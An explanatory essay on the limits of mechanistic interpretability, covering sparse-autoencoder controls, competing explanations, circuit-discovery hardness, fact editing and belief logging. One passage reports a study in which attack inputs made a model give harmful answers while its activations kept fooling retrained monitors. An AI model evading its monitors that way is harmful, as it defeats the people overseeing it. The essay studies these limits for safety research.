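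For each dictionary, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 entries. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the entry. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially in larger models. As a further control, the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

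The result of this control may arise because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find an entry for that word. The description "active on the word *carrot*" would then be true even though the network had learned nothing about carrots.

The researchers did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. They calculated the entropy of each entry's activity across tokens:

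H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the entry's total activity that falls on token i. An entry that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if entries there responded to more abstract properties. In random models it usually stayed lower.

The study therefore doesn't show that dictionaries for trained models are meaningless, but researchers should check their scores against those for a random copy.

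### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most optimistic answer to these problems. Their premise, which they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, is that networks contain implicit explanations. The ideal version of such an explanation, the *ur-explanation*, consists of the network's computations over its learned representations, and they argue that it is unique.

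If they are right, researchers are looking for something that already exists in the network, and some descriptions that fit its behaviour are wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate *behavioural* faithfulness, which concerns only outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which requires intermediate states that closely match the network's activations at each layer.

This distinction rules out a decision tree that only copies the network's answers. But an algorithm's intermediate state might be "a + b is 9", while the network's is a list of thousands of numbers. To say whether the two match, a researcher still has to choose a map between them, and the theorem shows how much depends on that choice.

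A full trace of every calculation uses the network's own numbers, and there is only one such trace for each input. But any description short enough to use has to leave something out, and there may be several good ways to choose what to leave out. So even if every network contains exactly one computation, it may have more than one symbolic description.

### Several descriptions can be true

Descriptions at different levels of detail need not conflict. In the counting network, for example, a reader can treat the count, h₁, more coarsely as "at least one switch is on", and h₂ as "both are on". The network then follows the rule "at least one, but not both". If any output above zero counts as on, this rule passes every possible interchange test:

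| h₁ | h₂ | Output, h₁ − 2h₂ | At least one? | Both? | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | on |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | no | on |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | no | yes | off |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | yes | yes | off |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | off |

The logical rule omits the difference between one switch and two in h₁, while the arithmetical formula keeps it. Both are true, but someone who wants to know what happens on a dimmer setting needs the formula. *Explanatory pluralism* is the view in philosophy of science that a phenomenon can have several good explanations. This view does not account for the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

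Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that researchers can map onto it, however contrived the mapping, because the mapping lets them control the network in principle. But they deny that every such mapping gives a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help with that.

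In their view, a less exact description is sometimes better. Suppose a network that compares pairs of objects makes a mistake on only one unusual pair. An algorithm that includes the mistake fits the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm, "check whether they match", fits slightly less well, but it may predict more about new objects, and it lets researchers call the unusual case an error.

This account explains why researchers reject absurd matches, but it makes the choice between descriptions depend partly on what people want to know. That is reasonable when two descriptions differ only in detail. It is less satisfying when they differ on which value the network calculates first, since that seems to be a fact about the network rather than the person studying it. Researchers can sometimes settle the question by finding a case where the descriptions predict different outputs, as they did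 with the Clock and the Pizza.

### One behaviour, many internal states

The most sceptical response is that researchers should stop claiming to have found *the* mechanism. It draws on multiple realizability, the idea from the philosophy of mind that different physical states can carry out the same function. A clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal, so we can't tell what is inside it just from knowing that it keeps time.

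Two experiments suggest that this also happens within a single network. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed layers from the language model Chinchilla 7B while it recalled facts. Other layers typically made up for about 70% of the loss. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues looked for inputs that would make a model produce harmful answers while its activations looked harmless to monitoring programs. Even when they retrained the monitor after each attack, they kept finding such inputs for more than 70 rounds.

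These results are a serious problem for anyone who finds one internal state that accompanies harmful answers and assumes there are no others. But they are evidence that a network has several mechanisms, not that one mechanism has several equally good descriptions. On any one run, the network still has one set of activations, and a researcher can be right or wrong about what they do.

Non-uniqueness therefore casts more doubt on the claim that researchers have found the only mechanism than on the claim that they have found a mechanism. They can have good evidence that certain activations act as a variable on the inputs they tested. To claim that nothing else in the network does the same job, they have to search for alternatives, as Wang and colleagues did when they removed the name-mover heads and found the backup heads.

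## Could a faithful description be too long to understand?

A description of a network can be accurate but useless if it is too long for anyone to read or keep in mind. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small can be described in a short table, but it covers only one kind of sentence. A large language model has also learned facts about history, cooking, programming and thousands of other subjects. If those facts cannot be summarized briefly, an accurate description of the whole model might be as hard to understand as its weights.

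### The argument from a complicated world

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that a programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students can understand every line. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog without pointing to them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people can understand the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, but that what the network learns probably can't be compressed into a form people would understand.

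Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compression with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried to write one in instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules for playing Go well have a long tail, so that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still make a large difference.

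A game can be easy to compress even if it can be played out in an enormous number of ways. Suppose two players face two heaps of a million counters each. They take turns removing one or more counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The second player can always win by taking the same number of counters from the other heap. A domain is hard to compress when it lacks regularities like this symmetry between the heaps.

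Everyday knowledge is a better example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know about 30,000 categories of objects and store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that matches people across so many subjects has to store a comparable amount of information, and a much smaller version would perform worse. When they wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken networks were unreadable.

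Circuits in language models also sometimes have a long tail of connections that each add little. In an ordinary model, the last few percentage points of the score of a circuit for identifying indirect objects took thousands of extra connections. It took far fewer in an adversarially trained model, so a long tail can come from the training as well as the task.

The lack of a short description doesn't by itself rule out understanding. An atlas can't be much shorter without leaving out places, but a child can learn how to find any place in it from the page and grid square given in the index. A description of a language model might likewise have a short part explaining how the model finds and combines facts, and a long part listing the facts. Lillicrap and Kording propose a similar division for brains, between compact principles and incompressible data, though their principles concern anatomy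 and learning.

How neatly a trained model divides this way is an open question. Induction heads belong in the short part, because they work on any repeated token. The arithmetic heuristics in Llama3-8B are harder to place, because the model's procedure for arithmetic is itself a list of narrow rules.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers look for a proof that a readable description is impossible, but they don't claim to have one. They allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They also propose a demanding test, which is that engineers should be able to use the language to write a powerful network without training one.

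### Computational irreducibility

A short, exact description can also explain very little. The training code, the random starting weights and the rule for generating examples determine every weight in the network that adds modulo 113. They would fit on a few pages, but a researcher would still have to run the training and study the result to discover the circle.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram connects machine learning to what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much work as running the process itself. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one by one is reducible, because the formula 100 × 101 ÷ 2 gives 5,050 at once.

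Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, which fills a grid with zeros and ones, row by row. Each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. The new cell is 1 if exactly one of these statements is true:

- the left cell is 1;
- at least one of the other two cells is 1.

If the first row contains a single 1, the middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The column looks random, and nobody has found a formula that predicts it without working through the rows.

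Wolfram Media's description of the essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* presents learning as "sampling complexity" rather than the product of hidden design. On this view, training selects a computation that happens to give good answers, even if a person wouldn't recognize its steps. Bolzonello's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning Some Minimal Models Notes* concludes from the essay that irreducibility makes the available computations rich enough for training to avoid getting stuck, but also rules out the kind of general explanation that science usually gives.

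Irreducibility does not prevent every kind of understanding. Anyone can understand how each cell in Rule 30 gets its value, even if nobody can work out a later row without computing the rows before it. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know what a network does with one input can run the network on that input. Irreducibility would be a more serious problem for questions about all inputs, such as whether any prompt could make a model reveal a password, because nobody can run every prompt.

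Some of what training produces is reducible. The modular addition network uses angles and cosines, and a short formula predicts most of what it does, even though it could have contained an arbitrary computation. Wolfram's general picture of learning does not settle how much of a language model resembles Rule 30 and how much resembles the addition network.

### Ten words for every neuron

Suppose Cammarata is right and nearly every neuron has a main job that someone can describe in ten words. Qwen3-32B, the model in his 2026 audit, has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or 1,638,400 in total, according to its published configuration. The table gives the length of a list of these descriptions and the time needed to read it at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day.

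| Model | Neurons | Length of list | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 3.1 million words | 26 days |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,638,400 | 16.4 million words | 137 days |
| Qwen3-32B, with a description for each pole | 1,638,400 | 32.8 million words | 273 days |

A determined person could read the longest list in under a year but could not remember it. The list would also omit every connection between neurons. A neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, so Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion possible pairs. Most of these effects are probably negligible. But even if only one pair in a million mattered, describing each in ten words would add another 13 million words, and describing attention would add more.

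People already use reference works that are too long to read in full, because they look up only the entries they need. A good index to a language model's neurons could help someone find out how the model completes a particular sentence. It would help less with a question about the whole model, because answering it might require reading every entry.

### What the dictionaries fail to reconstruct

The calculation assumed that every item in the vocabulary has a description. A sparse autoencoder also leaves part of each activation undescribed, namely the remainder x − x̂, which is the activation minus its reconstruction. A larger dictionary usually leaves a smaller remainder, but Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that the error seems to level off above zero.

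Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this remainder in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They divided it into "linear error", which a linear formula applied to the original activations can predict, and "nonlinear error", which is the rest. Linear error made up about half of the remainder overall, but its share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the layer and the dictionary.

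In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries per token stayed the same. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this pattern and are percentages of the variation in the activations.

| Dictionary | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 | 12 | 30 |
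| Medium | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Large | 3 | 12 | 15 |

If the pattern continues, even an extremely large dictionary will barely reduce the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also found that large dictionaries do poorly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

They then trained new autoencoders on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well and produced entries that were harder to interpret, which suggests that this error contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could capture. Even so, when they replaced activations with imperfect reconstructions, both kinds of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

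This is evidence of a limit on sparse autoencoders, but not necessarily on description in general. The outputs of autoencoders in earlier layers predicted some of the nonlinear error, so it can't all be noise. The remaining error also depends on which units the description uses. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through a model's own neurons, which leave no reconstruction error because their activations are the values the model computes. A description in terms of neurons is difficult to understand because it has to list so many of them.

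The AI newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah as saying that a large part of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Researchers can measure only the part of this that appears as reconstruction error.

In October 2026, Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, a figure that covers much more than reconstruction error. Hilton is vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center, which aims to find mechanistic explanations of networks, according to *Returning to ARC*, an announcement by the centre's executive director. He is therefore an informed judge, but *Media Monitor* reports his estimate without a supporting calculation.

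The meaning of Hilton's 0.01% depends on the unit. In a model the size of Qwen3-32B, it is about 164 neurons or 3.3 million weights. Even the discouraging 2023 result for GPT-2 XL, in which 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, is 170 times his figure. So he was presumably thinking of something harder than naming neurons, such as explaining how they work together. His number is best read as an expert's judgement that almost everything remains unexplained.

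### Short circuits that are hard to find

Even if a short description exists, finding it may take too much computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how the computation needed to find a circuit, defined as a subset of the network's neurons, grows with the size of an MLP. The number of subsets doubles with each added neuron. The same is true of attention heads, so the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Nobody can test them all, so researchers need an algorithm that finds a circuit without checking most of them.

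In one problem that Adolfi and colleagues define, an algorithm receives a network, one input and a size limit. It must return a circuit within the limit that produces the same output as the whole network on that input, or report that none exists. They prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the cases get larger, although nobody has proved it.

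Restricting the problem to shallow networks does not generally make it easy. Many of the hard problems also stay hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size, or if the algorithm only has to be right with high probability.

Finding a circuit that works on every possible input can be harder still. In the counting network for the hall light, h₁ alone gives the right output of 1 when one switch is on, so it is a sufficient circuit for that input. With both switches on, h₁ gives 2, and the network needs h₂ to correct it. A researcher who tested only the first input would have found a small circuit that fails when both switches are on. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between known inputs and all inputs helps explain why circuits can look faithful in experiments when they aren't.

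Easier problems can still give useful answers. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it. For a single input, if the neurons were deleted one at a time in any order, some deletion would break the behaviour, because the whole network reproduces it and an empty one presumably doesn't. The neurons left just before that deletion form a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeatedly halving the search range would find such a deletion among 1,638,400 neurons in about 21 tests. The method is reliable, but the circuit it finds might still contain most of the network.

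If the usual belief about NP-hard problems is right, worst-case hardness means that no fast method can be guaranteed to work on every network, but trained networks may not be among the hard cases. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route through many stops is NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume they are special. Anyone who expects the search to be easier for trained networks therefore needs to say which property makes it easier. The results also apply to AI agents, since a hard search problem is hard for any computer.

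In practice, researchers use fast methods that have no guarantee. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier evidence that one common method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts for the same behaviour. The paper proposes a way to certify that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the examples used to find it. A hard search might produce such unstable results, but so could a model that handles paraphrases differently or has several good circuits.

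### Can structure make a large network simple?

A network can be large and still do something simple. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a linear network with 5,000 neurons. A full table of its connections has 25 million entries, but the connections are so regular that the network's activity stays within six dimensions. Six numbers therefore describe its state at any moment, and the paper recovers this description from the network's response to random noise.

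Trained networks sometimes turn out to be simple too. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. To do this, the network has to match points in one image to points in the other. When the researchers traced the weights, they found that it worked mainly by using negative weights to suppress wrong matches, where one would expect it to look for good ones. That strategy can be stated in one sentence, although the network has far too many weights to list.

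Lillicrap and Kording could accept both examples, because they expect short descriptions wherever the world is simple. Geometry determines how two views of an object differ, but no similar principle determines what people know about balloons. Structure in the data is therefore a good reason to expect short accounts of particular skills, such as judging depth, copying a list or breaking a line, but a weaker reason to expect a short account of a model's factual knowledge.

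### Do explanations get easier as the map fills in?

Cammarata thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding a few chosen parts. In the passages thezvi quotes, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each answer restricts the remaining ones. For example, a researcher who knows that a neuron's strongest inputs respond to discounts, cheap products and satisfaction can more easily guess that it tracks pleasure at a bargain. Cammarata adds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize.

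This could greatly reduce the work of writing the descriptions, but it would not shorten the finished list. Mistakes could also spread. A wrong answer in a crossword usually produces an impossible word eventually, but a vague label such as "positive feelings" might fit its neighbours whatever they turn out to be.

Researchers could test the idea by hiding the labels of some neurons and predicting them from the labels and connections of the others. If Cammarata is right, the predictions should improve as the share of labelled neurons grows. Researchers should check the predicted labels against those neurons' activations on new text, since two vague labels can agree without either being right.

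### When AI agents do the reading

According to Hyperdimensional, Cammarata also argues that AI agents can do much of this analysis at a very large scale. Hindustan Times reports that he used modern AI tools to re-examine a sample of GPT-2 XL's neurons. An agent can read 16 million words without tiring, so the reading times calculated earlier would no longer be a limit.

It is less clear who would then understand the network. An agent could write a summary short enough for a person, but the summary would have to leave out most of what the agent read. Or the agent could keep the full description and answer people's questions about it. People would then get useful answers without understanding the network themselves, much as a patient relies on a doctor's reading of a scan. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording suggested that future superhuman AI systems might understand trained networks that people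 never could.

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians could understand why those cases were sufficient without working through them all by hand. An agent's account of a network would similarly be acceptable if people understood its overall argument and had a reliable way to check the details.

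An agent that explains a network is itself an opaque network, so people need to check its claims, usually by intervening on the network being explained. If the agent claims that a neuron carries the 1 when the network adds two numbers, a person can change that neuron and see whether the answer changes by 10. For a few small networks, a compact proof provides a stricter check.

### Partial accounts for particular purposes

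Many uses of interpretability don't require a description of the whole model. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests needs an internal signal that reliably accompanies them, but doesn't need to know how the model writes rhymes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They planned to focus on specific safety problems, measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems, and use simple methods where those were enough. Astral Codex Ten describes a wider shift among researchers, from hoping for a single technique that would explain everything to using a variety of partial ones.

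Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), arguing that a model whose weights fill a terabyte probably has no explanation short enough for a person to understand. They also argued that years of research on mechanisms had produced little of practical use. They pointed out that scientists usually study other complex systems through large-scale patterns rather than starting from the smallest parts, and they recommended doing the same for AI. Researchers would look for patterns across many activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and use them to monitor or change a model's behaviour.

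Their argument seriously challenges the hope that agents or a growing map will make a whole model understandable to people, since neither would shorten the description. The success of simple directions in the AxBench comparison also supports their recommendation. But the argument is much weaker against accounts of single mechanisms. Researchers studying line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, started from small parts of it and arrived at a short account that correctly predicted how "@@" would disrupt the mechanism.

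Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has similar doubts but draws a different conclusion. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports that he said in an October 2024 talk that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He hoped instead that an AI's process for reaching answers could be divided into interpretable parts. That would mean designing systems to work in readable steps, even if the network carrying out each step remains opaque.

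A partial account can show that a model has a mechanism, but not that it lacks one. A company can't rule out a hidden tendency to deceive by explaining only some of the model's parts. Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons applies here too. Using AI agents to label every neuron would widen the search, but if they mislabelled only 1% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, 16,384 labels would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

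## Can what a network represents be stated in human concepts and propositions?

Correctly labelling every neuron in a model would not tell us what the model treats as true. Labels such as "key" and "refrigerator" name concepts, but only a proposition, such as "the key is in the refrigerator", can be true or false. People use propositions to explain one another's behaviour. For example, they might say that Henry opened the refrigerator because he wanted the key and believed it was there. Explaining a network in the same way requires something inside it that corresponds to a particular belief, and philosophers doubted early on that this would exist.

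### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions about animals as true or false. Ten were true. They encoded each proposition as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "Dogs have paws" is 11000011 00110011. The digits feed four hidden neurons, which feed one output. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

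If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights and 5 biases. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects many answers, so nobody can point to the part that stores "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many of their weights and biases, and no single difference corresponded to the added fact, whereas adding a fact to a database creates one new entry.

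Ramsey and colleagues argued that this conflicts with *propositional modularity*, a set of assumptions behind ordinary talk of beliefs. The assumptions are that beliefs have meanings, cause actions and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is no longer running. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he used. Ramsey and colleagues held that it makes no sense to ask which of Network A's stored propositions produced an output, because they all act together.

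They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released, does not exist. They did not argue that human memory does work this way.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the network might store propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the addresses can delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought their critics had to give some reason to expect one.

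Another reply identifies a belief with the pattern of activations that a proposition produces in the hidden neurons. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep their beliefs even when they aren't using them. Many people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time. Identifying a belief with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern avoids this problem, but they saw no way for one disposition in Network A to be active while another was idle, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

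The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs at too low a level. Researchers had grouped the activation patterns of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, and found that the patterns divided into vowels and consonants. Networks trained from different random weights showed similar groupings. This is a good answer to Ramsey and colleagues' claim that the many networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a scientific theory could use. It answers the Clouseau example less well, because a group of patterns for vowels resembles a concept more than a belief that could be active or idle.

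*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that arguments of this kind depend on the premise that everyday psychology is a theory and so could turn out to be false. Someone who thinks belief talk only summarizes what people are disposed to do can accept Network A as a model of memory and still talk about beliefs.

The argument also doesn't establish that facts with shared storage are inseparable. For example, a memory with two weights could output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where 3 means Paris and 1 means Rome. The table shows what happens when an editor changes the weights from (2, 1) to (1, 0) to change the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome.

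| Landmark | Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | 3 (Paris) | 1 (Rome) |
| Colosseum | (1, −1) | 1 (Rome) | 1 (Rome) |
| Louvre | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 (nearer Paris) | 1 (Rome) |

Both weights help to store every fact, and the edit changes both of them. The stored location of the Colosseum stays the same because its input is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's, so a change made along one has no effect on the other. The Louvre's input overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, so its stored location changes too. Whether facts that share weights are separable therefore depends on how much their inputs overlap. For a large model, researchers have to find out by experiment whether they are.

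### Editing one fact in a language model

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts in language models. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) illustrates their method, causal tracing, with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped answering "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from the last token just before the output, the most important place was in a middle layer.

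They edited the MLP weights in that region to make the model answer "Rome", with a change chosen to disturb other stored associations as little as possible. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to travel to Rome. The edit therefore changed more than one sentence, which is some evidence that the fact is separable. Later versions of the method changed thousands of facts at once.

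But the edited facts are narrower than beliefs. Chalmers reports that the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Edits also seem to attach to words more than to concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that popular editing methods often failed to carry an edit over to related facts, such as the country that a relocated landmark is now in. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in the same year that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit, so a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

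Failing to draw a conclusion doesn't by itself show that a belief is missing. Ramsey and colleagues point out that Henry can believe the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. The failure in the reverse direction is harder to excuse, because someone who thought the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could surely name a famous tower there. Editing seems to separate out a link from a subject to an answer. This link is more modular than one would expect from Network A, but it is less than common sense requires of a belief.

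### What a log of beliefs and goals would need

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to aim for *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar states. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, then the goal of making that move. He calls the wider project propositional interpretability.

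Each entry needs a proposition and an *attitude*, the system's stance towards that proposition. A list of active concepts supplies neither. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents a war, a safety researcher needs to know whether the system predicts the war or is trying to bring it about.

No log could be complete, because each belief arguably brings endless others with it. Someone who believes that it is raining, for example, would also believe that it is raining or that pigs fly. Chalmers suggests recording only active states, or only the most significant ones. He places active judgements in a network's activations and lasting beliefs in its weights, so a network could keep a belief about kangaroos while processing something else. He uses these terms broadly and does not assume that AI systems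 have minds. In his sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

To fill in a log, researchers also need a principle for deciding what an internal state represents. Chalmers describes two that philosophers often combine: a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with (the *information* principle), or whatever the system uses it to stand for in later processing and behaviour (the *use* principle). Williams and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask what makes a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. The images that activate the disputed neuron 4e:55 suggest "V shape", but someone applying the use principle would also check whether later layers use the neuron to recognize cats.

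The table summarizes how far Chalmers thinks four existing methods go.

| Method | What it could add to a log | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | A stored fact | Works on one chosen fact at a time; no goals or probabilities |
| Probes | Whether a chosen proposition is true in a small, known world | Researchers must already know the right answers; no goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active features | How concepts combine into propositions; attitudes |
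| Written chains of thought | Whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often inaccurate about the internal process, and incomplete |

Circuits leave a similar question open. The attribution graph that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin shows steps in a computation, but it doesn't show whether the model represents the proposition that Dallas is in Texas or only has "Texas" active when the computation requires it.

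Researchers have made some progress on propositions. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues used the earlier work on binding tags to build *propositional probes*. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third identifies which name goes with which country. Their outputs can be combined into a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method assembles new propositions from known parts, but only of types that the researchers chose in advance. There has been less progress on goals, because nobody has an independent record of a model's goals to train a probe on.

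### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

A log in English can contain only what English can express, and a network may use concepts that no human has. Chalmers allows for this and suggests that researchers may need new notation. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player.

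They assumed that a concept is a direction, v, in the network's activations. To find one, they compared positions along the line of play AlphaZero chose with positions along a line it considered and rejected, and searched for a direction that satisfied

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected),

where z is the list of activations for a position. They kept a concept only if it passed two filters. It had to be teachable, meaning that another chess network improved at choosing the relevant moves after training on examples of it. It also had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

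Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concept. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though by different amounts.

The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it can't separate improvement due to the concepts from improvement due to practice with unusual puzzles. The teachability filter also removed concepts that a second network could not learn, so the result doesn't indicate what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

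The study is still relevant to whether people can understand a concept that has no name. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as children learn "dog" without a definition. If the concepts did transfer, lacking a word for them is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for experts with years of related knowledge. But someone who learns to recognize a pattern from examples may be unable to write down its rule, which a written symbolic redescription requires.

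### How often does a label predict the activity?

For concepts that people do have, researchers can score a verbal description of a neuron by how well a language model predicts the neuron's activity from it. In OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, only about 0.3% of the neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues found that even the most confident of these descriptions had high error rates, and they found little evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions implied.

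The much better scores in recent work, such as the 95% that Tigges and colleagues obtained, depend partly on the test. Suppose a feature is active on 1 in every 1,000 tokens, and its label fits 90% of those tokens and 1% of the others. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the label is right 94.5% of the time. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, it fits 90 of the 100 active tokens and 999 inactive ones, so a token that fits the label has only about an 8% chance of activating the feature. A label can therefore indicate a feature's subject well without accurately defining the feature.

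### Translating activations into English and back

A single label also has to fit every case in which a feature is active. *Natural language autoencoders* instead write a new description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the estimate is close to the original.

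The copies produce nonsense at first, so the researchers start by training both on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. At that stage the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to 60% to 80%.

In one test, the researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. In the description of the activation at the line break, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended its second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The change sometimes produced odd sentences, but it shows that words in the description can correspond to something the model uses.

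The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to a user whose first language was "really" Russian, even before any plausible clue appeared in the prompt. Researchers later found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with answers in the original language.

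Individual statements are much less reliable. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad statements about a text's theme were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text, but they could not do this for claims about the model's thinking.

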